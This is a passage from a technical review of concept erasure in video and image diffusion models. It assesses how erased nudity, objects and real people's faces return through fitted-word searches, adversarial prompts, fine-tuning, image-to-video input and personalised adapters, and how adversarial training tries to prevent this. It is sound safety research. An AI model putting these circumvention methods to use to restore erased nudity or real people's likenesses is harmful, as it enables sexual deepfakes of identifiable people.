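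Their results contain some indirect evidence that the erasure is suppression. On CogVideoX-2B after T2VUnlearning, a search that began from a random vector ended at a nudity rate of 19.43 per cent, slightly below the erased model's 19.63 per cent. A search that began from the vector for the concept's name reached 28.90 per cent. Both searches used reference clips of nudity, so access to the clips was not enough to bring nudity back. The random search may have got stuck, but the difference could also be due to how T2VUnlearning works. It trains the video network and leaves the text encoder alone, so the word "nudity" keeps its meaning in the encoder, while the adapter learns to react to that word and to prompts like it. A vector close to the word's, but different enough to avoid triggering the adapter, would then recover the concept.

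Recoveries above 100 per cent are also hard to interpret. Under a negative prompt on CogVideoX-2B, detections of buttocks fell from 650 in the original model's clips to 449 after erasure, then rose to 925 after probing. Xie and colleagues suggest that erasure introduces biases which the fitted word exploits. The explanation may be simpler. They used automatic classifiers to select reference material that showed the concept, so the fitted word probably steers towards nudity more strongly than the ordinary test prompts do. The original model might also exceed its own baseline if given a fitted word. Without that comparison, a recovered share of 100 per cent could mean a complete recovery, or a partial one measured against too low a baseline.

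### Searching real words, and reusing a fitted one

A prompt search looks for a sequence of real words or word fragments, which anyone could type into a hosted service. Xie and colleagues tried an existing prompt search method, P4D-K, on CogVideoX-2B after T2VUnlearning. It raised the nudity rate only from 19.63 to 20.45 per cent, a recovered share of 2 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the fitted word. They argue that concepts in video models are spread across space and time, which makes them hard to find by searching over separate words.

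One run on one model is weak evidence for such a general claim, and results on Wan2.1 suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues tested FADE against four collections of adversarial prompts. The most successful, based on P4D, produced nudity in 32.1 per cent of attempts against FADE, compared with 41.9 per cent for VideoEraser, 54.2 for the refusal vector and 76.4 for the unedited model. Success per attempt is a different measure from a nudity rate, and Li and colleagues give no figure for ordinary prompts on the same scale, so a recovered share can't be calculated. Still, the result shows that adversarial prompts can fairly often make a video model produce nudity after erasure.

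Results on ordinary prompts also don't reliably predict which method will resist such wording. On CogVideoX-2B, CLEAR leaves less nudity than T2VUnlearning under ordinary prompts (14.6 per cent against 19.6). But *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* reports that CLEAR lowered the rate on the Ring-A-Bell prompts by less than a third, from 31.8 to 22.2 per cent. In Xie and colleagues' test on the same collection, T2VUnlearning lowered it by more than two-thirds, from 36.5 to 11.4 per cent.

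The effect of adding the fitted words to the Ring-A-Bell prompts varied by erasure method. With SAFREE, the nudity rate rose from 17.4 to 32.3 per cent, a recovered share of 78 per cent. The recovered share was 31 per cent with negative prompts and only 10 per cent with T2VUnlearning, where the nudity rate rose by 2.6 points. Xie and colleagues describe the words as transferring effectively to these outside prompts. This is fair for SAFREE, but with T2VUnlearning most of the recovery they had measured on their own prompts did not carry over.

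A word fitted against one erasure method can also work against another. The word fitted against T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX-2B raised the nudity rate under a negative prompt from 42.82 to 60.02 per cent, compared with 56.16 for the word fitted against negative prompts. With SAFREE, it raised the rate from 35.16 to 41.63 per cent. Xie and colleagues infer that different erasures leave a partly shared trace of the concept. A simpler explanation is possible, because negative prompts and SAFREE both run on the original network. The word evidently represents nudity in that network as well as in the one T2VUnlearning trained, and a safeguard aimed at the usual word doesn't fully block a new one. One person could find such a word and share it with others as a very small file.

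Transfer between models was much weaker. A word from CogVideoX-2B raised the rate on CogVideoX-5B from 11.12 to 12.92 per cent. Transferring words between the CogVideoX family and Wan2.2-5B, in either direction, slightly lowered the rate.

### How firm the numbers are

Xie and colleagues ran everything with one random seed, so their results don't directly measure how much chance contributes. The nudity percentages are consistent with tests of 100 clips per model. In the worst case, where each clip shows nudity either throughout or not at all, two runs with rates of 20 to 30 per cent would typically differ by about six points by chance. Many clips show nudity only part of the time, and the runs probably shared their prompts, so the variation from chance should be smaller. The rises of 9 and 13 points for T2VUnlearning are therefore probably real, but the 1.28-point rise on CogVideoX-5B could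 easily be noise.

Differences between papers also suggest that measured rates can vary by several percentage points. The same three researchers wrote *PROBE* and *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, and both papers state the same seed, but their results differ. The nudity rate for SAFREE on Wan2.2-5B is 45.76 per cent in one and 48.7 per cent in the other. The unedited CogVideoX-2B scores 36.45 and 31.8 per cent on the Ring-A-Bell prompts.

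The recovered share also depends heavily on the search. For T2VUnlearning on CogVideoX-2B, it drops from 25 to 7 per cent without the alignment objective, and to 4 per cent if the search starts from an average of several word vectors. The largest set of reference clips gave a lower rate than the default set. The reported 28.90 per cent is the highest result among the variations tested. Choosing the best search makes sense for finding out whether anything remains, but choosing the highest of many noisy results tends to overstate the recovery.

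The reference clips may also make the search look more effective than it would with real footage. They come from the unerased model, so they show the kind of nudity that the network could generate before the erasure, which should make them easier to reproduce.

### When a search finds nothing

Xie and colleagues accept that a failed search doesn't prove the concept was removed, but they are less careful about faces, where they attribute one failed search to an erasure that nearly removed the identity.

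In image models, the outcome can depend heavily on who does the searching. Pham and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both fitted words to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that ESD-u had erased. Pham and colleagues restored average recognition of ten objects to 60.1 per cent, whereas Lu and colleagues reached 31.8 per cent on a set of objects and painters' styles. The different concepts may explain part of the gap, but a developer who saw only the lower figure would have thought the erasure considerably stronger.

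A concept can also return without a special word. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that, across many erasure methods, erased image models could still generate high-quality images of the erased concepts from random starting noise that was reasonably likely to occur. Lu and colleagues show individual images in which extra noise during generation restored a concept after an input search with the same prompt and seed had failed. These include images from models erased with gradient ascent and STEREO, two of the methods that had best resisted the search. Xie and colleagues tried neither approach on video.

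There is direct evidence that the search on CogVideoX-5B fell short. The word fitted on the smaller CogVideoX model produced slightly more nudity on CogVideoX-5B than the word fitted on CogVideoX-5B itself (12.92 per cent compared with 12.40). The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that the search on CogVideoX-5B found the best available input. The recovered share of 3 per cent is therefore closer to a lower bound on what the model can still generate than to a measurement of what the erasure left behind.

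## Recovering a concept by further training

Someone who has downloaded a model can keep training it. A fitted word can only use what the network still responds to, whereas further training can restore the response itself. Training also produces a model that generates the concept when prompted with its ordinary name, and that model can be shared. Anyone who can change the weights can also search for inputs without changing them, so the recoveries that Xie and colleagues measured on video models are a minimum for what such a person can achieve.

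### Why a small update can be enough

Erasure usually changes a model very little. T2VUnlearning trains a low-rank adapter $BD$ for a matrix $W$. If the developer merges the two and publishes only the sum, a second adapter of the same size can cancel the first exactly:

$$(W + BD) + (-BD) = W$$

Reversing the erasure therefore requires training no more weights than the erasure did. Someone who has only the erased model doesn't know $B$ and $D$, but training on examples of the concept moves the weights in roughly the right direction. If the network can still draw a garbage truck and only its response to the words is wrong, training has to correct only that response. Any nearby weights that produce garbage trucks are enough, so training doesn't have to recover the original ones.

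Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, turn this idea into a definition, under which an erasure has not genuinely removed a concept if a small change to the weights and the prompt gives the concept a probability above zero. But they don't say how small. Enough training would teach Wan2.1 to draw a tench, so without a limit, the tench would count as something the model already knew.

A control experiment can supply that limit. The tester compares how much training it takes to bring back the erased concept with how much it takes to teach the same model a similar concept it never had. If the erased concept takes much less training, this suggests that the model is relearning it, while equal amounts suggest that the erasure removed it. Some concepts are harder to learn than others, so the tester should use several unfamiliar ones. A stricter control would compare the erased model with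 one trained from scratch without the concept. Pham and colleagues could do that with handwritten digits, but training a full-size video model from scratch is prohibitively expensive.

A recovered share can't replace this control because it measures only how much of the concept came back. A share of 100 per cent could come from either relearning or new learning.

### Concepts that return by accident

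An erased concept can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) call this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. They applied seven erasure methods to the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned each erased model on harmless pictures. In one test, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained on 250 pictures of ten others. In another, they erased cars, ships and birds and then trained on pictures of other things, such as trout, roses and lobsters.

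The table shows the percentage of test images in which a classifier found the erased concept, before and after fine-tuning. Unsafe content covers hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, but not nudity. UCE rewrites weights with a formula, MACE combines a formula with adapters, and the other methods train the network.

| Method (image model) | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
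| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |

The celebrity classifier is right on more than 99 per cent of the original model's images. On that basis, the recovered share for celebrities is about 95 per cent for ESD and 37 per cent for MACE. Some of the smaller rises mean little because the erasure had hardly worked. UCE, for example, left unsafe content in 64.9 per cent of images before fine-tuning.

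Resurgence can also happen quickly. In one test with MACE, the model began to generate erased celebrities again after 2% of the standard amount of fine-tuning. Resurgence increased with the number of concepts erased for ESD, but not for the other six methods. A few fine-tuned models drew an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car when asked for an aeroplane, but on fewer than 1% of prompts.

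Suriyakumar and colleagues describe the fine-tuning pictures as seemingly unrelated to the erased concepts, but this understates how related the celebrity pictures are. Training on ten famous faces teaches a model to turn a famous name into a face, which is the ability the erasure had disrupted. The experiment doesn't show that training on landscapes would bring a face back. The researchers also generated the celebrity pictures instead of collecting photographs. If the unedited Stable Diffusion made them, training on them may have restored more of the network's original behaviour than training on a hobbyist's own photographs would.

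UCE resisted this kind of fine-tuning far better than the trained methods did. It redirects each erased name to something generic, such as "a celebrity", and training on other names does little to change that. But in Lu and colleagues' tests, UCE was the easiest method to defeat by searching for inputs that bring back the erased concept, so its ranking depends on which attack is tested.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, using a toy model that predicts noise by multiplying its noisy input by a single matrix. Erasure sets the matrix to zero along the directions that represent the concept. Along one such direction, the model's prediction is $w x_t$, where $x_t = \alpha x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$ is the usual mix of picture and noise, and $w = 0$ after erasure. Fine-tuning minimizes the average of $(w x_t - \epsilon)^2$, which is smallest at

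$$w^\star = \frac{\sigma}{\alpha^2\lambda + \sigma^2}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the average squared value of the new pictures along that direction. In this model, the best weight is never zero, so fine-tuning starts to undo the edit whatever the pictures show.

However, a weight can move without the concept returning. Suppose $\alpha^2 = \sigma^2 = 0.5$. If the new pictures contain nothing along the erased direction, $\lambda$ is 0 and $w^\star$ is about 1.41. The model then treats everything along that direction as noise and removes it, so the concept stays out of the picture. If $\lambda$ is 1, $w^\star$ is about 0.71, and the model keeps part of what lies along that direction. So in the toy model, a concept returns only when the new pictures share directions with it, as one face does with another. The theorems set lower limits on how far the weights move but don't address whether the concept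 reappears. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis may not extend to real networks.

*SPQR* (2025), a safety benchmark for image models, supports the experimental finding. It tests defences against general fine-tuning, adaptation to other languages and specialisation in particular subjects, and reports that many degrade substantially. The failures include models treated with STEREO, which had held up well against input search.

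### Deliberate recovery

Training on the concept itself is a harder test. Liu and Zhang erased ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ESD and UCE. They then retrained the erased models, either on example pictures of the concept, much as hobbyists teach a model a new subject, or by reversing ESD's erasure objective. The table shows the average recognition rate for the ten objects as a percentage, with the recovered share, calculated from the scores, in brackets.

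| Erasure (image model) | Original | Erased | After reversed objective | After example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 (102%) | 47.0 (63%) |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 (59%) | 58.3 (74%) |

The complete recovery from ESD may be weak evidence that the erased model's own weights had kept the concept. In the reversed objective as Liu and Zhang write it, the training target comes from a different model, apparently the original. If so, the erased model was partly learning to reproduce the original's predictions. The results with example pictures are better evidence because they don't depend on those predictions.

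Liu and Zhang report no control with an unfamiliar concept, but their results for cassette players are a rough substitute. The original model produced a recognisable cassette player only 6.75 per cent of the time. After training on example pictures, the rate was 5 per cent for the model erased with ESD and 9 per cent for the one erased with UCE, while English springer spaniels returned to 82 and 76 per cent. If such a short training run could teach a model any object, cassette players should have improved too. But this is only one object, and the classifier may be bad at recognising it.

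Liu and Zhang also used the cassette player to measure how long recovery training takes. On a single consumer graphics card, it took about four minutes with example pictures and six with the reversed objective. Since the original model could hardly draw a recognisable cassette player, these times don't show how long a successful recovery takes.

Training on example pictures can also add something the original model lacked. For painters' styles erased with ESD, the average similarity score was 0.219 in the original model, 0.093 after erasure and 0.666 after training on examples, a recovered share of 455 per cent. The training can also make recognition worse. In the model erased with UCE, it lowered recognition of golf balls from 68.5 to 15 per cent.

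*Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk et al., 2025) tested more erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by training a small adapter on a few images of the erased concept, which took about 15 minutes. The first four columns of figures below show the recovered share. The last shows the Fréchet inception distance after nudity erasure. This distance measures image quality, with lower scores being better, and the original model scores 17.

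| Method (image model) | Nudity | Parachute | Church | Garbage truck | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60% | 81% | 72% | 49% | 18 |
| SPM | 58% | 65% | 75% | 21% | 17 |
| SalUn | 8% | 85% | 62% | 51% | 34 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18% | 4% | 18% | 8% | 19 |
| EraseDiff | 7% | 52% | 51% | 17% | 233 |
| SHS | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 129 |

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, where the concept returns quickly, from long-term forgetting, where it is hard to bring back. Which type occurs depends on both the method and the concept. SalUn's erasure of nudity counts as long-term, but for each of the three objects, more than half of what SalUn had erased came back. EraseDiff and SHS kept nudity out largely by ruining the model, as their distances of 233 and 129 show.

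AdvUnlearn resisted recovery on all four concepts and did little harm to image quality. Polowczyk and colleagues suggest that it replaced the original knowledge with something else. A simpler possibility is that AdvUnlearn changed only what the image generator receives. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder, while their adapter retrains the network that generates the image. That network may have kept its knowledge of nudity but received the wrong vectors from the encoder. Stable Diffusion's unedited encoder is public, so a person could use it to restore the right vectors without any training.

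Another of their results suggests that the knowledge was still there. After erasure with AdvUnlearn, a search for adversarial prompts produced nudity in 22 per cent of tests, retraining without a search produced it in 25 per cent, and the two together produced it in 62 per cent. An erasure that looks durable against each method separately can fail when someone combines them.

The paper's best evidence that retraining revives knowledge the model already had comes from a test in which the training pictures couldn't have taught it everything that returned. The researchers took a model erased with ESD, retrained it only on pictures of nude men, and then asked it for pictures of women. NudeNet's detections of female genitals rose from 5 to 49, compared with 44 for the original model. Training on women likewise raised detections of male genitals in pictures of men from 1 to 22, compared with 24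 originally. NudeNet sometimes misidentifies sex, so the exact counts are uncertain, but such errors can't explain rises this large. The model must have kept much of its knowledge of anatomy through the erasure.

### What carries over to video

Researchers do not appear to have published any test that fine-tunes an erased video model and measures how much of the concept returns. In March 2026, Xie and colleagues wrote that no earlier study of video erasure included adversarial recovery tests, and their own search keeps the model's weights fixed. Li and colleagues used adversarial prompts in the robustness tests they reported in October 2026. Any estimate of how easily a video model relearns an erased concept therefore has to come from image models.

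Most of that evidence comes from models built on a U-Net, an older convolutional design. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that researchers designed and tested most erasure methods on early versions of Stable Diffusion, which use U-Nets. FLUX.1, a newer image model, is a better guide to video because, like Wan and HunyuanVideo, it is a transformer trained with flow matching.

Polowczyk and colleagues erased nudity from FLUX.1 with ESD, which left it at 53.9 per cent of its original level. Retraining raised it to 94.2 per cent, a recovered share of 88 per cent. But armpits accounted for 28 of the 43 NudeNet detections added by retraining. For genitals, female breasts and buttocks, the count was 29 in the original model, 16 after erasure and 22 after retraining, a recovered share of 46 per cent, though from very small numbers. *Concept Score Relearning* (2026) presents another relearning attack,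 meant to apply across model architectures.

Experiments on video models give some further reasons to expect relearning. Ye and colleagues found that erasing "beagle dog" also weakened a video model's ability to generate other animals. If neighbouring concepts share weights, training on other animals could plausibly restore some of the model's ability to generate beagles. Li and colleagues compared the 16 adapters that FADE had trained for different concepts and found that a common pattern made up about 78 per cent of the change. Much of what the adapters learned was therefore general suppression rather than specific to each concept. If a developer merged similar changes into a model's weights, retraining that recovered one concept by undoing the common pattern might also weaken the erasure of the others.

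Erasure methods don't transfer well from images to video. When Li and colleagues applied four image methods to Wan2.1, average recognition of the erased objects fell from 77.8 per cent to 54.0 with MACE, the most effective, and only to 71.6 with UCE. UCE resisted accidental resurgence in Stable Diffusion, but that is of little use to a video developer if the method barely suppresses the concept.

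Training a video model also takes longer. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports erasing a concept from an image transformer in about 35 minutes on one data-centre chip, while each of FADE's adapters took about four hours on a different chip. These times are for erasing, but relearning involves the same kind of small update, so they roughly indicate the difference. A run of several hours would discourage casual users more than determined ones. Training may not require long clips, either, since Li and colleagues trained their adapters on 17-frame clips and the erasure held in 81-frame ones.

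It is harder to predict how a concept would return across the frames of a video. A model might relearn what a parachute looks like before it relearns how one drifts, or the parachute might return in only a few frames of each clip. Experiments on image models can't show which of these would happen. A developer who starts from someone else's weights may also inherit a hidden trigger planted before the erasure. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) found that such triggers can survive erasure in image models.

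Among the video methods, T2VUnlearning seems the most likely to be undone by ordinary fine-tuning, because it has the same training target as ESD. Like UCE, formula edits such as ICE and the refusal vector may survive training on other subjects but fail when someone trains on the concept itself.

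## Erasing a real person's likeness

A developer who erases a public figure from a video model wants prompts with that person's name to stop producing their face, without changing any other face. The second aim is harder because, as Ye and colleagues point out, faces resemble one another more than objects do, so erasing one person is more likely to damage the model's depictions of others. Every face has the same parts in nearly the same places, and a likeness depends on small differences in their shape and spacing.

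### Scoring a likeness

The usual measure is ID-similarity. A face-recognition network called ArcFace converts a picture of a face into a vector, and pictures of the same person produce vectors that point in similar directions. If $a$ is the vector for a generated face and $b$ the vector for the real person, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{ID-similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

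A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Two unrelated people usually score close to 0 and can score slightly below it. A score of 0.65 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees, and 0.26 to about 75 degrees.

Ye et al. and Xie et al. both use this measure, but neither gives a score at which a viewer would start to recognise the person. A low score is also ambiguous, because the video could show either a realistic stranger or a badly distorted face.

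### One face at a time

Ye and colleagues used T2VUnlearning, which trains the video network to steer away from a prompt, to erase five public figures one at a time. For each person they generated 17-frame clips from 30 prompts. On CogVideoX-5B, the average score for the erased person fell from 0.385 to 0.116. But the average also fell to 0.254 for the other four, whom the model was supposed to keep.

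The table shows how much each erasure reduced ID-similarity, calculated from the reported scores. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage drop for the erased person, and the second is the average percentage drop for the other four people.

| Person erased | CogVideoX-2B | CogVideoX-5B | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Merkel | 74 / 41 | 47 / 16 | 50 / 14 |
| Barack Obama | 57 / 34 | 75 / 43 | 81 / 4 |
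| Donald Trump | 51 / 14 | 66 / 31 | 59 / 13 |
| Joe Biden | 60 / 36 | 76 / 62 | 25 / 0 |
| Elizabeth II | 81 / 11 | 80 / 17 | 64 / 10 |
| Average | 65 / 27 | 70 / 34 | 58 / 8 |

The problem is clearest for Biden. On CogVideoX-5B, erasing him cut his similarity score by 76 per cent and those of the other four people by 62 per cent, so the model had mostly become worse at drawing all five. On HunyuanVideo, the other four scores did not fall, but the erasure hardly worked. Biden's score fell by only a quarter, to 0.299, which is higher than Merkel's score in the unedited model (0.267).

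Resemblance between faces doesn't fully explain how much erasing one person damages a model's likenesses of the others. On CogVideoX-5B, erasing either of the two women did the least damage, as one might expect in a group with three men. On CogVideoX-2B, however, erasing Merkel did the most damage. With 30 prompts per person, some of these differences may be due to chance.

HunyuanVideo seems to keep other faces much better than the CogVideoX models do, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the model's robustness. But they also trained it differently, using a weaker setting and adding a preservation term that they didn't use on the CogVideoX models. For faces, this term protected one of the other four people, picked at random, so the average for the "preserved" faces includes one that the training explicitly protected. Even if that person lost nothing, the remaining three would have lost only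 about 11 per cent on average, so protecting one face can't account for the whole difference.

The localization term can't protect other people's faces, because its mask protects only what surrounds the erased face in a clip. Another person's face appears in a different clip, in the kind of patch that the adapter has learned to change. *FOMO* (2026), a newer method for video models, also uses a mask to protect the rest of the scene and reports effective suppression of public figures. Its mask may likewise do little to protect other people's faces.

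Erasure also came close to failing in some cases, which the averages don't show. On HunyuanVideo, scores for erased faces averaged 0.174 with a standard deviation of 0.140. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 4 per cent would still exceed the unedited model's average of 0.414. Someone who needs only one good fake picture can keep generating clips until one succeeds.

### Thirty faces at once

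Li and colleagues erased 30 celebrities at once from the smallest Wan2.1 model and checked ten others they wanted the model to keep. They scored every frame with a celebrity detector, which names the person it recognises, so their figures aren't comparable with ID-similarity scores.

| Wan2.1-1.3B | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Retained celebrities recognised (%) | Fréchet video distance (lower is better) |
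|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 88.6 | 90.8 | 147 |
| Refusal vector | 60.3 | 71.2 | 190 |
| VideoEraser | 19.8 | 74.5 | 209 |
| FADE | 6.4 | 86.1 | 163 |

FADE did best on both counts. It lowered recognition of the retained celebrities by 4.7 points, compared with 16.3 for VideoEraser. The refusal vector was barely selective, since it lowered recognition by 28 points for the celebrities it was meant to erase and by 20 points for those it was meant to keep.

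FADE's selectivity probably comes largely from its prompt-based router. A prompt that names a retained celebrity should leave all 30 adapters off, so only the light edit to the weights affects the clip. This protects other people's likenesses effectively, but it doesn't require the network to distinguish faces. A prompt that describes an erased politician by office and appearance, but not by name, might also leave the adapters off.

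A shared first name could also switch on the wrong person's adapter, which may explain part of the small loss among retained celebrities.

An average of 6.4 per cent could include celebrities who weren't erased at all. Two such failures among the 30 would alone produce a rate of 5.9 per cent, and Li and colleagues don't give separate scores for each person. The detector may also miss a face that people would still recognise. Human raters and a vision-language model backed up FADE's object scores but didn't assess faces, and the tests with adversarial prompts covered only nudity. FADE's result is therefore good evidence that it suppresses likenesses under ordinary prompts, but it doesn't show whether they can be recovered.

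### Searching for Obama and Trump

The only recovery results for faces in video models come from PROBE. Xie and colleagues erased Obama and Trump with T2VUnlearning, then kept the model's weights fixed and fitted a made-up word for each man to 30 reference clips from the unerased model. The table gives their ID-similarity scores and the recovered share calculated from them.

| Model | Person | Original | Erased | Probed | Recovered share |
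|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | Obama | 0.4653 | 0.2684 | 0.2834 | 8% |
| CogVideoX-2B | Trump | 0.6503 | 0.2621 | 0.2966 | 9% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Obama | 0.6548 | 0.0600 | 0.0945 | 6% |
| CogVideoX-5B | Trump | 0.6233 | 0.1232 | −0.0066 | −26% |

The recoveries are small, and for Trump on the larger model, CogVideoX-5B, the fitted word made the face less like him. Obama's score on that model rose by 0.0345, which Xie and colleagues describe as a 57.5 per cent improvement. The percentage is large only because his starting score was very low. Trump's score on CogVideoX-2B rose by the same amount, but from a higher start, so the improvement was 13 per cent.

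Human raters saw no recovery. On CogVideoX-2B, their average rating for the two faces was 1.450 in the original model, 0.825 after erasure and 0.550 after probing. On CogVideoX-5B, it fell from 1.450 to 0.350 and then to 0.125. Agreement between raters was low on the smaller model (0.21) and moderate on the larger one (0.46). Still, viewers found the faces harder to recognise after probing, which is poor evidence that probing recovered them.

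The frame-by-frame curves add no independent support. Xie and colleagues say the curves show CLIP similarity for faces, but the curves' reported averages match those of the ID-similarity scores above. On CogVideoX-5B, that average fell from 0.0916 after erasure to 0.0440 after probing.

These scores also aren't comparable with those of Ye and colleagues. In their tests, the unedited CogVideoX-2B scored 0.262 for Obama and 0.261 for Trump, almost exactly what Xie and colleagues measured after erasure. Different prompts or reference photographs could explain why an intact likeness in one paper scores about the same as a suppressed one in the other.

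Xie and colleagues say the search failed on Trump because the erasure had removed nearly all of his identity, leaving too little to work with. Their own figures don't fit this explanation. Before the search, Trump's score on CogVideoX-5B was twice Obama's, so his identity had been erased less completely than Obama's, yet the search raised Obama's score and lowered Trump's.

A simpler possibility is that the search is badly suited to faces. A face may fill only a small part of the frame, so a word that reproduced a dark suit and a lectern could match much of a reference clip even if the generated face belonged to someone else.

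Xie and colleagues report face results only for T2VUnlearning, so the small recoveries could mean either that the erasure was thorough or that the search was weak. Searching for a face suppressed only by a negative prompt would have tested the strength of the search, as it did for objects.

Evidence from image models supports the second reading. When Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned models from which celebrities had been erased, the celebrities reappeared for most erasure methods, including ESD, the method most similar to T2VUnlearning. We would learn more from a similar test on a video model than from another search for a word.

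### Faces from outside the model

A user who has a photograph of the person may not need anything that the erasure removed. An image-to-video model animates a picture $r$ supplied along with the prompt $c$, so the network's prediction becomes $v_\theta(x_t, c, r, t)$. The picture provides the likeness, and the prompt can be as bland as "a woman talks to the camera". The network needs only a general ability to make faces move and speak, which its developer wants to keep.

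Ye and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all ran their face tests on text-to-video models, so the tests don't measure how an erased model handles a supplied picture of the person. T2VUnlearning's adapters change visual tokens and could conceivably distort a familiar face even if it came from a picture, but their training doesn't require them to do so when the prompt omits the name. FADE's router takes only the prompt as input, so it wouldn't detect a face that appears only in the picture.

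The other route is a personalised adapter trained on pictures of one person. Anyone who downloads it can generate that person with the matching model. For image models, *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable deepfake model variants on a single platform, downloaded almost 15 million times since 2022, according to ASIS International's *Researchers*, a report for security professionals. In a detailed analysis, 96 per cent of the variants targeted identifiable women.

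The true number is probably higher. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* notes that the study counted only public models on reputable platforms. It is less clear how far the pattern extends to video, where training an adapter takes more computing power. *Privacy-Aware Synthetic Video Benchmarking and Relational Evaluation for Worker-Under-Suspended-Load Detection* (2026), a workplace-safety study, adapted an open image-to-video version of Wan2.2 with only eight synthetic clips. The researchers' high-end consumer graphics card could run the model but not train it reliably, so they moved the training to a professional card with three times the memory. They trained it on worksite scenes, so the study doesn't show how much material a face would require.

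An adapter doesn't have to use the person's name either. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of 164 adapters for image models, including matched pairs trained on identical pictures of 19 real and ten synthetic people. One adapter in each pair responds to a readable trigger that reveals the person's identity, and the other to a meaningless string of letters and numbers. An erasure or a filter that relies on names would probably miss the second kind.

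An adapter trained on photographs of Obama can produce his face whether or not the model's weights still contain it. Its success therefore doesn't show that the erasure failed, and doesn't count as recovery in the sense of the earlier tests. To detect leftover knowledge, a tester would have to compare how much training an adapter needs to produce Obama's face with how much it needs for people who weren't in the model's original training data.

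Erasing names does essentially nothing to protect a private person. A developer can list 30 celebrities but can't list everyone whose photographs are online, and if a model never linked a private person's name to their face, there is no link to erase. For public figures, erasure removes the easiest route, typing the name, but leaves the other two open.

To make a sexual deepfake, a model must also be able to draw a naked body, and a portrait doesn't give it that ability. How well nudity erasure holds up therefore matters more to most potential victims than which names are erased. But the experiments on image models showed that further training can restore this ability too.

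## Attempts to make erasure last

Ordinary erasure covers the prompts its developer thought of, but an adversary needs only one input or training run that the developer missed. Researchers have tried to prevent this by attacking the model during erasure, simulating later retraining, and keeping the concept out of the training data. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from image and language models.

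### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where developers attack a classifier while training it and teach it to withstand each attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied the idea to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, AdvUnlearn, nests one optimization problem inside another:

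$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta, c^*) \quad \text{where} \quad c^* = \arg\min_{c'} L_{\text{attack}}(\theta, c')$$

The inner problem simulates the attacker by searching for an altered prompt $c'$ that, given the current weights $\theta$, brings the erased model's prediction close to the original model's prediction for the concept. The outer problem then erases whatever that prompt revived, using the same reversed target as ESD and T2VUnlearning. The two alternate for 1,000 rounds.

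Zhang and colleagues tested the trained model with a different prompt attack from the one used in training. The table shows how often the model produced nudity and its Fréchet inception distance, where a lower distance means better images.

| Method (image model) | Part trained | Attack success (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 16.7 |
| ESD | Image network | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Image network | 43.5 | 26.5 |
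| AdvUnlearn | Image network | 64.8 | 19.9 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5 | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

Adversarial training alone made ESD more robust but noticeably lowered the quality of its images. AdvUnlearn therefore adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on 243 harmless prompts. In the image network, this penalty restored most of the quality but removed most of the added robustness. Combining adversarial training with the penalty worked well only in the text encoder.

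Putting the erasure in the encoder is a serious weakness in an open-weight model, because anyone can swap the public encoder back in. Zhang and colleagues present easy swapping as an advantage, since developers can plug the trained encoder into other models. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the trained encoder cut attack success from 95.7 to 16.2 per cent without further training. In DreamShaper, a less similar model, it reduced attack success only from 90.1 to 61.3 per cent.

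AdvUnlearn also protects less well against inputs that cannot be typed. When the attacker fitted an embedding for a made-up word, the attack's success rate rose from 21 to 39 per cent for nudity and from 8 to 44 per cent for garbage trucks. As with PROBE, the fitted embedding may itself have supplied some of the content that reappeared.

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) had already used adversarial training on a module added after each cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The module is 0.37 per cent of the size of the image network. Training alternates between fitting prompt vectors that make the erased concept reappear and updating the module to block them. A mask limits the module's changes to the part of the picture that responds to the concept's name.

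Huang and colleagues erased ten everyday classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs, one at a time. On plain prompts, Receler did little better than ESD, with the object still present in 14.9 per cent of images compared with 17.1 per cent for ESD. The gap was much wider on paraphrased prompts, which often described the object without naming it, at 17.6 per cent for Receler and 39.9 per cent for ESD. Receler also preserved the other nine classes better.

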